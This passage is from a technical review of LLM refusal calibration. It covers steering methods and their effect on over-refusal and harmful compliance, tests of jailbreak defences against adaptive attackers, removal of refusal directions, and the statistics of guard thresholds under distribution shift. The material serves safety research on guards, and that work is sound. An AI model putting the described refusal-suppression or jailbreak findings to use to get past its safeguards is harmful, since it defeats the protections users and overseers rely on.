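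Llama-3.1-8B answered 57.3% of the benign prompts in the hard part of OR-Bench without steering and 82.6% with energy-based steering. Its compliance with harmful prompts from HarmBench fell from 10.7% to 9.4%. The gain on benign prompts varied widely by model. Llama 2 7B improved from 14.8% to 78.4%, while three Qwen3 models, which refused less to begin with, improved by 1.7 to 5.6 points. The best competing method on Llama-3.1-8B, AdaSteer, also uses steering and reached 81.1%, about four fewer prompts out of 264, but it answered more harmful prompts (13.5%).

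Jiang and colleagues counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase such as "I cannot". An evasive reply without such a phrase would count as an answer, so the true gains could be somewhat smaller.

### Does one setting work on several models?

Chang and colleagues ran several of these methods on three small models, so we can compare the effects of the same setting across models. In each cell below, the first number is the share of OR-Bench's benign prompts that the model refused, and the second is the share of HarmBench's harmful prompts that it refused.

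| Method | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.26 / 0.68 | 0.04 / 0.67 | 0.55 / 0.77 |
| AdaCD | 0.23 / 0.58 | 0.02 / 0.52 | 0.57 / 0.79 |
| Self-CD | 0.07 / 0.46 | 0.18 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.69 |
| CAA | 0.09 / 0.51 | 0.11 / 0.70 | 0.66 / 0.80 |
| Removing a refusal direction | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.22 | 0.00 / 0.05 |
| Adding a refusal direction | 0.98 / 0.01 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.01 |

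Self-CD cut over-refusal on Qwen2.5-3B from 0.26 to 0.07 but raised it on Llama-3.2-3B from 0.04 to 0.18. Correct refusals fell on both models. The Qwen2.5-3B result looks like an ordinary trade-off, with fewer refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. On Llama-3.2-3B, both kinds of error became more common, which moving a threshold could not cause if the score ranks prompts properly.

CAA also changed direction. It adds a refusal vector, yet Qwen2.5-3B refused less of everything with it, while Qwen3-4B refused more of everything.

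AdaCD showed almost none of the benefit that Qi and colleagues reported. Over-refusal on OR-Bench changed by at most three points on any model, and two of the models refused far fewer harmful prompts with AdaCD. One reason may be that Llama-3.2-3B had almost no over-refusal to remove, but that can't explain the result for Qwen3-4B, which refused 55% of the benign prompts without AdaCD and 57% with it. In Qi and colleagues' test, the rate for the larger Qwen3-8B fell from 31% to 17%.

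These numbers come from Chang and colleagues, whose own method, RISA, competes with the others. They fitted RISA's probe and thresholds to each model but ran the other methods in their default configurations. Tuning α for each model might have improved some of those results. The table is therefore decent evidence that a default setting doesn't transfer between models, but weak evidence about which method is best.

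The last row looks wrong. Adding a refusal direction should raise refusals on all prompts, but here the models refused nearly every benign prompt and answered nearly every harmful one. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) found that adding such directions generally made models refuse prompts they had previously accepted, strongly in Llama models and more weakly in Qwen and Gemma. That matches only the benign half of the row. The harmful half closely resembles the row above it, as one would expect if the direction had the opposite sign on harmful prompts. This explanation is a guess, but the row shouldn't count as evidence against steering until someone has checked it. The removal row is less puzzling because Chang and colleagues included it to test suppressing refusals, not as a practical correction.

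Jiang and colleagues searched for the best settings separately for each model, using held-out prompts, evidently because they did not expect one setting to transfer. They chose a step size η of 0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.0 for Qwen3-1.7B. The number of layers they steered ranged from 3 to 20.

### New subjects, languages and longer conversations

Energy-based steering has the best evidence of transfer between topics. Jiang and colleagues trained their energy networks on 2,000 medical prompts, half of them harmful, and tested them on general benchmarks. With these networks, Llama-3.1-8B answered 82.6% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, compared with 83.7% when the networks were trained on 2,000 general prompts instead. The topic of the training prompts evidently mattered little for that model.

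Results are more mixed for models that answer questions about images. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) steered such models toward declining when the image did not show enough to answer. Refusals rose in most of the tested conditions, but the steering also turned some refusals into answers. These were abstentions, not safety refusals, so the results show only that a refusal direction can push individual replies the wrong way.

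There is little evidence on whether corrections transfer between languages. *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) derived refusal directions from English and from Chinese prompts in a model that fills in masked text instead of writing from left to right. The two directions worked best at nearby places in the network, which suggests that the two languages share much of the mechanism. But the experiment was about suppressing refusals. None of the studies described here, including this one, fitted a correction in one language and then measured false-positive and true-positive rates in another.

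Models that reason at length before they reply are harder to steer. In *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), steering at the end of the instruction overturned at most 39% of refusals when the original reasoning was kept, and up to 70% when it was removed. A steering strength that suits a model without written reasoning may therefore be too weak for a model that reasons first. Qi and colleagues switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode when they tested AdaCD, so how AdaCD behaves with reasoning on is unknown.

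Over-refusal also gets worse in long conversations. Yuan and colleagues built 30 harmless scenarios of 20 prompts each, such as a debate for an ethics course. DeepSeek-R1 fully answered 70% of the first five prompts, but only 56% of all twenty. A correction that works on the first few prompts could easily fall short by the twentieth, but Yuan and colleagues tested theirs only on single prompts.

### Attackers who respond to the steering

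A few papers have tested steering against adaptive attackers, and the results seem to depend on the direction of the steering. The favourable results come from methods that make refusal more likely or block attacks directly. *AlphaSteer* (2025) gave a white-box attacker full access to the steering and up to 200 optimisation steps. The attack succeeded 42.5% of the time on unprotected Llama-3.1-8B, 20.5% with a single refusal vector added to every prompt, and 4.5% with AlphaSteer, which learns when to add the vector.

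*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) reports a similar result for a model that reads images. Its defence removes a direction associated with jailbreaks whenever the activations extend too far along it. On 100 examples, the defence reduced the attack success rate from 79% to 12%, and an attacker with full knowledge of the defence reached at most 14%. In both papers, the people who designed the defence also ran the attack, and 200 steps are few for an attacker with a cluster of processors, which Nasr and colleagues would allow.

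Steering that reduces refusals did worse against adaptive attacks. *Steering Externalities* (2026) steered models towards compliance for benign purposes, then let black-box attackers revise their prompts in response to the models' replies. The steering made the models easier to jailbreak, even though the attackers could not see or change it. This result is more relevant to developers who want to reduce over-refusal.

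Energy-based steering also aims to reduce over-refusal. Jiang and colleagues tested it on multi-turn attacks, which succeeded less often against it than against the other methods they compared. However, they describe this as a test of transfer and do not report attacks adapted to the energy networks. Qi and colleagues tested AdaCD only on fixed sets of harmful prompts. Jain and colleagues assume that users of refusal tokens are not malicious, and they report no attack tests.

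## Which errors can a new threshold repair?

Rescaling a score or moving a threshold removes some errors completely and barely reduces others, depending mainly on whether harmful prompts still score above benign ones. Both corrections change only how the system uses a score it already has, whereas steering changes what the model computes.

### Why rescaling keeps the ranking

Take a harmful prompt with score s_h and a benign prompt with score s_b. Let g be any strictly increasing function, meaning that a higher input always gives a higher output. Then

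g(s_h) > g(s_b) exactly when s_h > s_b

and two scores tie after the correction only if they tied before it. AUROC depends only on how these harmful-benign pairs come out, with ties counting as half, so it stays the same. So do the available operating points, because g(s) ≥ g(t) exactly when s ≥ t.

Platt scaling with a positive slope is strictly increasing, but isotonic regression, another common calibration method, fits a step function, so it isn't. The steps create ties, which can change the AUROC, according to *Probability calibration* in the documentation for the scikit-learn software library. If a harmful prompt at 0.7 and a benign one at 0.6 are both mapped to 0.65, the pair counts as half a correctly ordered pair in the AUROC instead of a whole one.

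Temperature scaling also doesn't change any verdict at a cut-off of 0.5, because dividing the log-odds z by a positive number can't change their sign. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature for Llama-Guard on *XSTest*, which lowered the ECE on that dataset from 20.5% to 9.4%. On harmful prompts from HarmBench, the same temperature lowered the ECE only from 68.1% to 66.7%. No temperature can correct a guard that confidently classifies harmful prompts as safe, because the verdicts themselves are wrong.

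An intercept changes verdicts. With slope a and shift b, the system refuses at a cut-off of 0.5 when z ≥ −b/a. If a = 0.5 and b = −1, the cut-off on z is 2, which corresponds to an original score of 0.88. The system now answers prompts that originally scored between 0.5 and 0.88. Raising the threshold on the original score from 0.5 to 0.88 would have the same effect.

### When every score moves

Suppose a guard's raw scores follow a normal distribution in each class. Benign prompts have a mean of 0, harmful prompts have a mean of 3, and both standard deviations are 1. Write Φ(x) for the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. With a threshold t and class means μ_b and μ_h,

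false-positive rate = 1 − Φ(t − μ_b)

true-positive rate = 1 − Φ(t − μ_h)

AUROC = Φ((μ_h − μ_b)/√2)

The √2 appears because the difference between two independent scores has a standard deviation of √2. A threshold of 2.33 gives a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of about 75%.

Now change the scores in two different ways.

| Situation | Threshold | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | AUROC |
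|---|---|---|---|---|
| At calibration | 2.33 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Every score rises by 1 | 2.33 | 9% | 95% | 0.98 |
| Same, with a new threshold | 3.33 | 1% | 75% | 0.98 |
| Harmful mean falls to 0.5 | 2.33 | 1% | 3% | 0.64 |
| Same, with a new threshold | −0.17 | 57% | 75% | 0.64 |

If every score rises by 1, the system refuses nine times as many benign prompts. It also detects more harmful ones, so someone who looked only at detection would think the guard had improved. Raising the threshold by 1 restores both rates exactly. If every score falls by 1, lowering the threshold by 1 repairs the error just as easily, but the fall is more dangerous because detection drops to 37% under the old threshold.

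Real scores can behave much like this. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) report that a model update raised a probe's false-positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12% but lowered its AUROC by only 0.0058.

### When the scores overlap

The last two rows of the table show a different problem. Harmful prompts now have a mean score of 0.5, so most of them score in the same range as benign prompts. At the old threshold, the guard catches about 3% of them. To get back to 75%, the developer has to lower the threshold to −0.17, and the system then refuses 57% of benign prompts. An intermediate threshold of 0.25 catches 60% of harmful prompts but still refuses 40% of benign ones. No threshold restores the original pair of rates. Strictly increasing rescalings of the scores can't restore it either, because they change the threshold values but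 not the pairs of rates available.

Statisticians make a similar distinction for probabilities. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) splits a classifier's loss into calibration error, which the best possible post-processing would remove, and refinement error, which would remain. *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of calibration methods, adds that post-processing can't reduce refinement error but can increase it. Guards A and B, the imaginary guards used earlier to compare ECE and Brier scores, are extreme cases. Guard B's Brier score of 0.01 was all calibration error, and rescaling could reduce it to zero. Guard A's 0.09 was all refinement error, because no function of a constant score can separate the classes.

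Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, compared the two problems in a simulation with 1,200 examples. Moving all the scores left the AUROC at 0.804 but lowered accuracy at the old threshold from 73.5% to 55.0%. Refitting the threshold raised accuracy to 71.9%. The remaining shortfall seems to come from the refitting, because refitting on the original scores also gave 71.9%.

Varshney then weakened the signal that separated the classes without changing the noise. With the signal at 30% of its original strength, the AUROC fell to 0.670 and accuracy to 57.9%, and a new threshold raised accuracy only to 63.5%. This gain was 37% of what retraining the probe would have recovered. With a milder loss of signal, the share was 17%. Because the scores are artificial, the simulation doesn't measure how often either problem occurs in practice.

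Real shifts often mix the two. In *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's attention patterns to recognise harmful prompts. Its AUROC was 0.985 on prompts like those used in training and 0.850 on WildJailbreak, a set of prompts from another source. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, its F1 fell from 0.925 to 0.559, and the best threshold for WildJailbreak raised it only to 0.678. F1 also depends on the proportion of harmful prompts, so it's hard to say how much of the remaining gap comes from overlap. When Luo and colleagues reweighted the data so that the two classes counted equally, the best F1 on WildJailbreak rose to 0.796, while AUROC stayed the same.

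A new threshold could not repair the errors in some of Luo and colleagues' other tests. When they altered the surface form of both harmful and benign prompts, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, which is chance. On prompts translated into Japanese it was 0.228, so benign prompts usually scored higher than harmful ones. Reversing the sign of the score would raise that to 0.772, but it would also reduce the AUROC on the original English prompts from 0.985 to 0.015. Luo and colleagues attribute the Japanese result partly to an artefact of the translation, so it is weak evidence about how well such scores work on Japanese prompts in general.

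### Telling moved scores from overlapping ones

A fall in accuracy at a fixed threshold could come from either problem. If the model has changed but the prompts have not, the developer can score the same prompts with the old and new models and plot one set of scores against the other. Varshney recommends fitting a line to this plot. A slope of 1 with a constant offset means every score moved by the same amount. In the simulation, the strongest loss of signal gave a slope of 0.45.

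The slope alone doesn't show whether a new threshold would work. If an update halved every score, the slope would be 0.5, but the ranking would be intact and a new threshold would repair everything. Lost signal shows up as scatter around the line. Halving every score would produce no scatter, so the line would explain all of the variation (an R² of 1). In Varshney's simulation, R² was 0.72. Scatter can also be harmless if it only reorders prompts within a class, so a labelled sample is still the better test.

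When the prompts themselves are new, there are no earlier scores to compare them with, so the developer needs labelled examples of both classes. With benign examples alone, the developer would miss the overlap in the table, because the benign scores there did not change and the false-positive rate stayed at 1%. The overall refusal rate would hardly change either. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, it drops from about 1.07% to 1.00% while detection falls from 75% to 3%.

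### When harmful prompts become rarer

Label shift leaves the operating point where it was but makes the scores wrong as probabilities. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, derive the correction from Bayes' rule. If π is the share of harmful prompts at calibration, π′ is the new share, and p is the calibrated score, the corrected score is

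p′ = (π′/π)·p / [(π′/π)·p + ((1 − π′)/(1 − π))·(1 − p)]

It is easier to use with odds, which are p/(1 − p):

new odds = old odds × [π′/(1 − π′)] / [π/(1 − π)]

RISA's calibration data give a realistic starting point. Chang and colleagues fitted its Platt scaling on 100 harmful and 75 benign prompts, so π is 57%. Suppose an operator moves a score calibrated this way to a service where one prompt in a thousand is harmful. A score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. The share of harmful prompts had odds of 100 to 75 at calibration, and now has odds of 1 to 999. The new odds are

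9 × (1/999) / (100/75) ≈ 0.0068

and the corrected probability is about 0.7%.

Dividing the original odds of 9 by 100/75 gives 6.75, so this score is 6.75 times as common among harmful prompts as among benign ones. That ratio is the evidence from the prompt itself, and label shift doesn't change it. The original 90% combined this evidence with the base rate of a calibration set in which most prompts were harmful.

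The correction subtracts 7.19 from every score in log-odds. This change to the intercept preserves the ranking, so it can't separate classes that overlap. The correction also works only if the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. If harmful prompts get rarer and also start to look more like benign ones, the ratio of 6.75 is out of date and the corrected probability is wrong.

Operators often don't know the new share. Saerens and colleagues estimate it from unlabelled data. They correct all the scores using a guess, take the average corrected score as the next guess, and repeat until the estimate settles. On an artificial dataset, five rounds were enough. When the true share was 10%, down from 50% in training, the estimate was 14.7%, and correcting the scores with it raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%. Using the true share would have given 94.0%.

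That is a good result for a share of 10%, but a share of 0.1% is much harder to estimate. Saerens and colleagues also describe an older method, which infers the share from how often the classifier flags something and from its assumed error rates. Suppose an operator believes that a guard has a false-positive rate of 1% and a true-positive rate of 75%. If the false-positive rate is really 1.5% and 0.1% of prompts are harmful, the method estimates that 0.8% are harmful, because at such a low share the extra false positives outnumber the harmful prompts.

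### When the share of harmful prompts matters

The correction matters whenever someone reads the score as a probability. In the earlier example of normal distributions with means of 0 and 3, an operator might want to refuse prompts that are at least 80% likely to be harmful. With scores calibrated for a 57% share of harmful prompts, this rule catches 87% of harmful prompts and refuses 3.1% of benign ones. If only one prompt in a thousand is harmful, fewer than 3% of the refused prompts are harmful, far below the intended 80%. Correcting the scores makes the rule refuse only prompts that are at least 80% likely to be harmful, but it then catches only about 10% of harmful prompts. An operator who finds that unacceptable should choose a lower probability threshold rather than go back to treating the uncorrected scores as probabilities.

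The share also matters when a developer picks a threshold to maximise accuracy. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) tested this with probes that predict whether a model has seen enough of a video to answer a question. In seven of the twelve test settings, the model had seen enough only 13% to 29% of the time, and the old threshold was on average 23 percentage points less accurate than the best possible one. Refitting only the intercept on eight labelled videos closed 92.7% of that gap. However, even the best threshold in those settings was at most 2.8 points more accurate than always predicting "not ready". The problem is worse for refusal, because if one prompt in a thousand is harmful, a guard that refuses nothing is 99.9% accurate.

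A threshold based only on benign scores doesn't depend on how common harmful prompts are. If it refuses 1% of benign prompts, it will still refuse 1% when harmful prompts become a thousand times rarer, as long as the benign prompts stay the same. RISA's two thresholds each come from the scores of one class, so neither depends on the 57%. Correcting RISA's probe scores and converting its thresholds to match would leave every decision based on the probe unchanged.

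But the correction would not change the fixed scores that RISA's hand-written rules assign. For Qwen2.5-3B, the correction would lower the refusal threshold from 0.63 to about 0.0013. A prompt that matched a benign rule would still score 0.05, far above the new threshold, so RISA would refuse it. A developer who corrects the probe scores therefore has to convert the rule scores too, or leave both uncorrected.

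## What does research on recalibration show about shifted data?

Most research on calibration under distribution shift uses images. Blurring a photograph of a dog changes the image but not its correct label, so it is nearly pure covariate shift. This kind of shift is much harder to create with prompts.

### A temperature fitted on clean data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested ResNets, a common type of image classifier, on the datasets CIFAR-10 (ten classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). They fitted a temperature on clean images, then corrupted the test images in 16 ways, at five strengths each. Temperature scaling kept the ECE low under mild corruption, but the ECE rose significantly as the corruption became stronger.

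The table gives the quartiles of ECE across the corrupted versions of each dataset. With temperature scaling on CIFAR-10, for example, ECE was below 2.2% for a quarter of the versions, below 4.9% for half, and above 18.0% for a quarter.

| Dataset | No correction | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.7 / 12.7 / 28.8% | 2.2 / 4.9 / 18.0% | 3.1 / 3.7 / 11.0% |
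| ImageNet | 5.7 / 10.2 / 16.4% | 3.1 / 7.2 / 12.9% | 2.2 / 3.2 / 5.3% |
| Criteo | 4.1 / 9.7 / 13.5% | 5.5 / 11.3 / 14.9% | 4.4 / 10.0 / 14.1% |

On images, the temperature fitted before the shift was still better than no correction. An ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained networks, did better in most cases, but it needs ten networks instead of one.

The task in Criteo, a dataset of online adverts, is to predict whether someone will click. This is closer in form to refusal because there are two classes and one is less common (about 25% of examples). Temperature scaling did worse here than no recalibration. However, the shift was rather artificial, since Ovadia and colleagues replaced categories in the data with random ones.

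One temperature can't suit both clean and damaged data. Suppose that after calibration, a classifier's predictions with confidence 0.9 are right 90% of the time on clean images but only 60% of the time on blurred ones. Lowering the confidence on blurred images from 0.9 to 0.6 means dividing the log-odds by 5.4. Multiplying the temperature by 5.4 does this, but it also lowers the confidence on clean images to 0.6, where the predictions are still right 90% of the time.

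### Natural shifts and newer methods

Results on synthetic shifts like blurring don't always carry over to real ones. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a new hospital, a different scanner or photographs from another region.

For single models, the most effective change was adding photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the calibration set. There was about one texture for every ten ordinary calibration images, and each texture's label gave every class the same probability. With these extra images, temperature scaling did at least as well under shift as a more complicated method designed for shifted data. When the methods used the same textures, their results did not differ significantly.

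On several datasets, the methods that did best under shift were less well calibrated on familiar data. For ensembles, using the textures often made calibration worse, and the best approach was to calibrate each member without them and then average the predictions.

It isn't obvious how to use this method for refusals. A texture image belongs to none of the classes in a medical task, so it makes sense to label it as an even split between them. A soup recipe is unrelated to most safety benchmarks, but its correct label is "safe", not "50% harmful". Lowering confidence is also cautious when doubtful X-rays go to a doctor, but it can make a refusal system less cautious. If the system refuses requests that score 0.8 or higher, moving scores towards 0.5 leaves fewer above the threshold, so the system answers more harmful requests.

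Roschewitz and colleagues also found that classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated under shift than classifiers trained from scratch. This is mildly encouraging for guard models, which usually start from pretrained language models. But pretraining alone isn't enough. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 image encoders for satellite and aerial pictures, nearly all of them pretrained. They froze each encoder and trained a linear probe on its output, which is also how RISA gets its refusal score.

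On clean images, the average expected calibration error (ECE) was below 4%. Under simulated cloud of medium severity, average accuracy fell from 84% to 34%, and the probes remained overconfident. Temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images made almost no difference to the ECE under cloud, which went from 40.0% to 40.3% for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images and from 24.1% to 25.1% for encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs.

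Clean results were also little help in choosing an encoder. The correlation between encoders' ECE rankings on clean and clouded images was only 0.07, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Setting aside the least confident 10% of predictions stopped helping as the cloud thickened, because many errors were made with high confidence. An operator who sends only doubtful refusal scores to human reviewers could miss confident errors in the same way. A different probe, based on Gaussian processes, roughly halved the ECE under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

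### Weighting the calibration set

If the developer knows something about the new data, there is a more principled correction. Write p again for the distribution at calibration and q for the distribution afterwards. Under covariate shift q(y|x) = p(y|x), so for any loss ℓ, such as the one that Platt scaling minimises, the average loss on the new prompts is

Σ q(x)·p(y|x)·ℓ(x, y) = Σ w(x)·p(x)·p(y|x)·ℓ(x, y), where w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

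and the sums run over all prompts and labels. The right-hand side is an average over the old distribution, with each prompt weighted by w(x). The developer can therefore fit Platt or temperature scaling on the old labelled prompts by minimising Σ w(xᵢ)·ℓᵢ instead of Σ ℓᵢ. Park, Bastani and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrated Prediction with Covariate Shift via Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, and Pampari and Ermon (2020), in *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift*, both build on this identity.

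Suppose an operator calibrates on the general public and then sells the assistant to system administrators, so that technical questions rise from 10% of prompts to 50%. Technical prompts in the calibration data then get a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and other prompts get 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. If 100 calibration prompts received the same score, 63 of the 90 general ones might be harmful, but only one of the ten technical ones. That score corresponds to a 64% chance of harm without the weights and a 40% chance with them, because weighting makes the two groups count equally.

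That 40% depends heavily on ten technical prompts. If one more of them had been harmful, the answer would have been 45%. Pampari and Ermon give a bound on this kind of variance, which grows with the divergence between the two distributions. One version of the divergence is

d = Σ q(x)²/p(x)

and a common rule of thumb is that n weighted examples are worth about n/d unweighted ones. Here d is 2.8, so 1,000 calibration prompts do the work of about 360.

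In practice nobody knows p and q, so both papers estimate the weights with a second classifier, called a discriminator. It learns to tell calibration examples from new ones, and it needs no labels from the new data. If it trains on equal numbers of each and gives the probability g(x) that x came from the calibration set, then

w(x) = (1 − g(x)) / g(x)

A prompt with g = 0.2 gets a weight of 4. The discriminator has to be accurate, especially when some weights are large. Park and colleagues prove an error bound that multiplies the discriminator's error by (1 + U)⁴, where U is the largest possible weight. With U = 5, the factor is 1,296. This is a worst case, but the guarantee weakens quickly as U grows.

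The method works well when the weights are exact. Pampari and Ermon took two classes of CIFAR-10 and changed their ratio from 1:4 to 4:1, so they knew the correct weights. Ordinary temperature scaling had an ECE of 12.4% on the new mix. Weighting reduced it to 3.0%, close to the 2.7% they got by fitting on labelled examples of the new mix. When they added noise to the weights, the result could be worse than no calibration.

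Results with estimated weights are mixed. Park and colleagues moved a digit classifier from one set of handwritten digits (USPS) to another (MNIST), and weighting cut the ECE from 36.9% to 7.7%. When they moved a classifier from MNIST to photographs of house numbers, weighting raised the ECE from 10.3% to 25.5%. Their full method also learns features on which the old and new data look alike. It lowered the ECE on the house numbers to 8.6%, but with a standard deviation of 5.6 points between runs.

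Salvador, Voleti and colleagues (2021), in *Frustratingly Easy Uncertainty Estimation for Distribution Shift*, tested Park and colleagues' weighting method on a model trained on ImageNet photographs and applied to black-and-white sketches. The ECE was 22.3% with no correction, 16.1% with plain temperature scaling and 38.8% with weighting. They attribute similar failures on corrupted images, where the old and new data were very different, to bad weight estimates. Weighting therefore seems least reliable on large shifts, where a developer would most want it.

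### Weighting a threshold

The same weights can correct a threshold based on benign scores. *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method, called weighted conformal prediction. The unweighted version assumes that a new benign prompt is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of scores, which isn't true under covariate shift.

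Suppose we have n + 1 benign prompts and don't know which one is new. If prompt i is the new one, it came from q and the rest came from p, so the likelihood of the whole collection is

q(xᵢ) × Πⱼ≠ᵢ p(xⱼ) = w(xᵢ) × Πⱼ p(xⱼ)

The last product is the same whichever prompt is new. The probability that prompt i is the new one is therefore its weight divided by the sum of all n + 1 weights. To keep the false-positive rate at or below α, the system refuses a new prompt x with score s only if

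[w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ) over calibration prompts with sᵢ ≥ s] / [w(x) + Σ w(xᵢ) over all calibration prompts] ≤ α

The prompts this rule would refuse account for at most a fraction α of the total weight, so the chance that the new prompt is one of them is at most α. If all weights are equal, the rule uses the ordinary conformal threshold.

Strictly, p and q here should be the distributions of benign prompts. But if the labels follow the same rule before and after the shift, the ratio for benign prompts is the overall ratio times a constant, which cancels in the formula. In that case, the operator can estimate the weights from unlabelled traffic.

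In the system administrator example, 100 of the 1,000 benign calibration prompts are technical, but half of benign traffic now is. Suppose the guard gives high scores to prompts with words like "kill", so the 100 highest scores all belong to technical prompts. The unweighted 5% threshold refuses a prompt if at most 49 calibration prompts score at least as high. This refuses about half of technical prompts, so the false-positive rate on the new traffic is about 25%. With weights of 5 for technical prompts and 0.56 for the others, the system refuses a technical prompt only if at most nine calibration prompts score at least as high. It then refuses about 10% of technical prompts and none of the others, so the overall rate returns to 5%.

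The guarantee requires the true weights. The formula also includes the new prompt's own weight, which can prevent the system from refusing rare prompts. In this example, the calibration weights add up to 1,000. A prompt with a weight above 52.6 would make up more than 5% of the combined total, so the system could never refuse it, however high its score.

### Learning from several kinds of data

Some methods avoid density ratios by learning in advance how calibration varies. Yu, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling*, assume that the calibration data come from several known domains, such as different hospitals. A single temperature can look fine on the pooled data and still be wrong for most of the domains. Their method has three steps:

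1. Fit a separate temperature on the labelled data from each domain.
2. Train a linear regression to predict that temperature from the model's internal activations.
3. For each new input, predict a temperature and use it to rescale that input's score.

The method needs neither a domain label for the new input nor data from the new domain. A ResNet calibrated on microscope images of cells from four experiments and tested on 14 others had an average ECE of 13.8% with a single temperature and 5.3% with predicted temperatures. On corrupted ImageNet pictures the improvement was smaller, from 5.7% to 4.6%. The calibration data there included clean images and the weakest and strongest corruptions, and the test used the strengths in between, so the new domains were close to those used for calibration. Similarity also matters for the paper's theoretical bound, which is useful when the new domain resembles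 some mixture of the known ones.

An operator could treat languages, subjects or customer groups as domains and fit a temperature for each. Unlike a single temperature, this can change the ranking of prompts, so AUROC could rise or fall. For example, if two prompts have log-odds of 2 and 3 and predicted temperatures of 1 and 3, their corrected log-odds are 2 and 1. As with a single temperature, verdicts at a cut-off of 0.5 don't change as long as the predicted temperatures are positive.

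Salvador and colleagues instead simulate shifted data by pixelating the calibration images at five strengths. They fit a temperature to each pixelated set and to the originals, then use the temperature from the set whose average confidence is closest to that of the new, unlabelled images. On the sketches, this reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) to 10.7%, from 16.1% with ordinary temperature scaling, and 100 unlabelled images were about as good as the full set for choosing the temperature. But when they moved classifiers between artworks, clip art, product pictures and photographs, the average ECE was 14.3%, slightly worse than the 14.0% with no correction.

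A developer could try this with misspelled or paraphrased prompts. Its weakness is that it measures the shift by average confidence. If a guard stays confident while its accuracy falls sharply, as the probes on satellite images did, the new prompts will look like clean ones and the method will choose too low a temperature.

### Which changes in prompts meet the assumptions?

None of these studies tested refusals, but the assumptions behind weighting can still be checked against particular cases. Weighting needs unlabelled prompts from the new setting, calibration prompts that overlap with them, accurate weights and unchanged labels. Operators usually have the unlabelled prompts once a service is running, but have none before launch. Whether the other conditions hold depends on the kind of shift.

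| Change | Do old and new prompts overlap? | Are the correct labels unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| More questions from a familiar group of users | yes | yes |
| A language missing from the calibration set | no | mostly |
| A new policy for the same users | yes | no |
| A deliberately unusual attack prompt | barely or not at all | yes |

Weighting was designed for the case in the first row, but even there the weights are hard to estimate. Prompts rarely repeat word for word, so the discriminator has to compare features such as the topic or the model's activations. The labels must then depend on those features in the same way before and after the shift. Suppose the only feature is the topic, and questions about picking locks come mostly from locksmiths at calibration and mostly from burglars later. Even if the topic's weight were exactly right, the rate of harm among the old lock questions would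 no longer apply.

The correction can also become unreliable when the discriminator works too well. Benchmark prompts tend to be tidy, while real users make typing errors and paste in half a document, so a discriminator could separate the two almost perfectly by style alone. Nearly all calibration prompts would then get weights close to zero, and the few that looked like real traffic would determine the whole correction. With 175 calibration prompts, as in RISA, the correction might depend on only a handful.

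This problem is worse for harmful prompts because they are rare. If one prompt in a thousand is harmful, 10,000 unlabelled prompts contain about ten harmful ones. The discriminator can learn how ordinary prompts have changed, but almost nothing about how harmful ones have. If only the share of harmful prompts has changed, the label-shift formula is a simpler tool.

If a language is missing from the calibration set, p(x) is zero and the weight is infinite, so an operator cannot learn how a guard scores Japanese prompts by reweighting English ones. Extrapolation could be badly wrong. Luo and colleagues' classifier, for example, ranked translated harmful prompts below benign ones. The operator needs at least some labelled Japanese prompts.

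Weighting also fails when the policy changes but the prompts do not. Suppose an assistant for children should no longer answer "What is LSD?", but users send the same prompts as before. The discriminator correctly finds no difference between the old and new prompts, so every weight is 1 and the weighted correction is identical to the old one, even though the labels are out of date.

An attacker's prompt usually keeps its label, since a harmful request is still harmful when disguised. But the overlap fails, because the attacker looks for text that the calibration set doesn't cover, which makes p(x) close to zero and the weight huge or undefined. There is also no fixed q to estimate, because the attacker can change the prompts again after the correction is in place.

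Weighted conformal prediction can't refuse such a prompt if the prompt's own weight exceeds the allowed share, because its rule for refusing is meant to protect benign users. A matching rule for overturning refusals, meant to protect against answering harmful prompts, couldn't overturn a refusal of that prompt either. A system like RISA with both rules would therefore leave even a harmful first reply in place, which few operators would want. RISA's distance gate already does this for unfamiliar prompts.

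## Do refusal scores and thresholds hold on unfamiliar prompts?

Guard models and probes have to classify prompts that their developers never saw. Several research groups have tested how well they do this by calibrating or training on some datasets and testing on others. In these tests, nobody revises an attack to get past the classifier, so the failures come from the change of prompts alone.

### Nine guard models on twelve datasets

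In October 2024, Liu and colleagues published a calibration test of nine guard models on twelve datasets. Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts a confidence above 90%, which their accuracy did not justify. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, 14.4%, but its ECE ranged from 4.4% to 33.8% across datasets. Llama-Guard's ranged from 9.0% to 68.1%.

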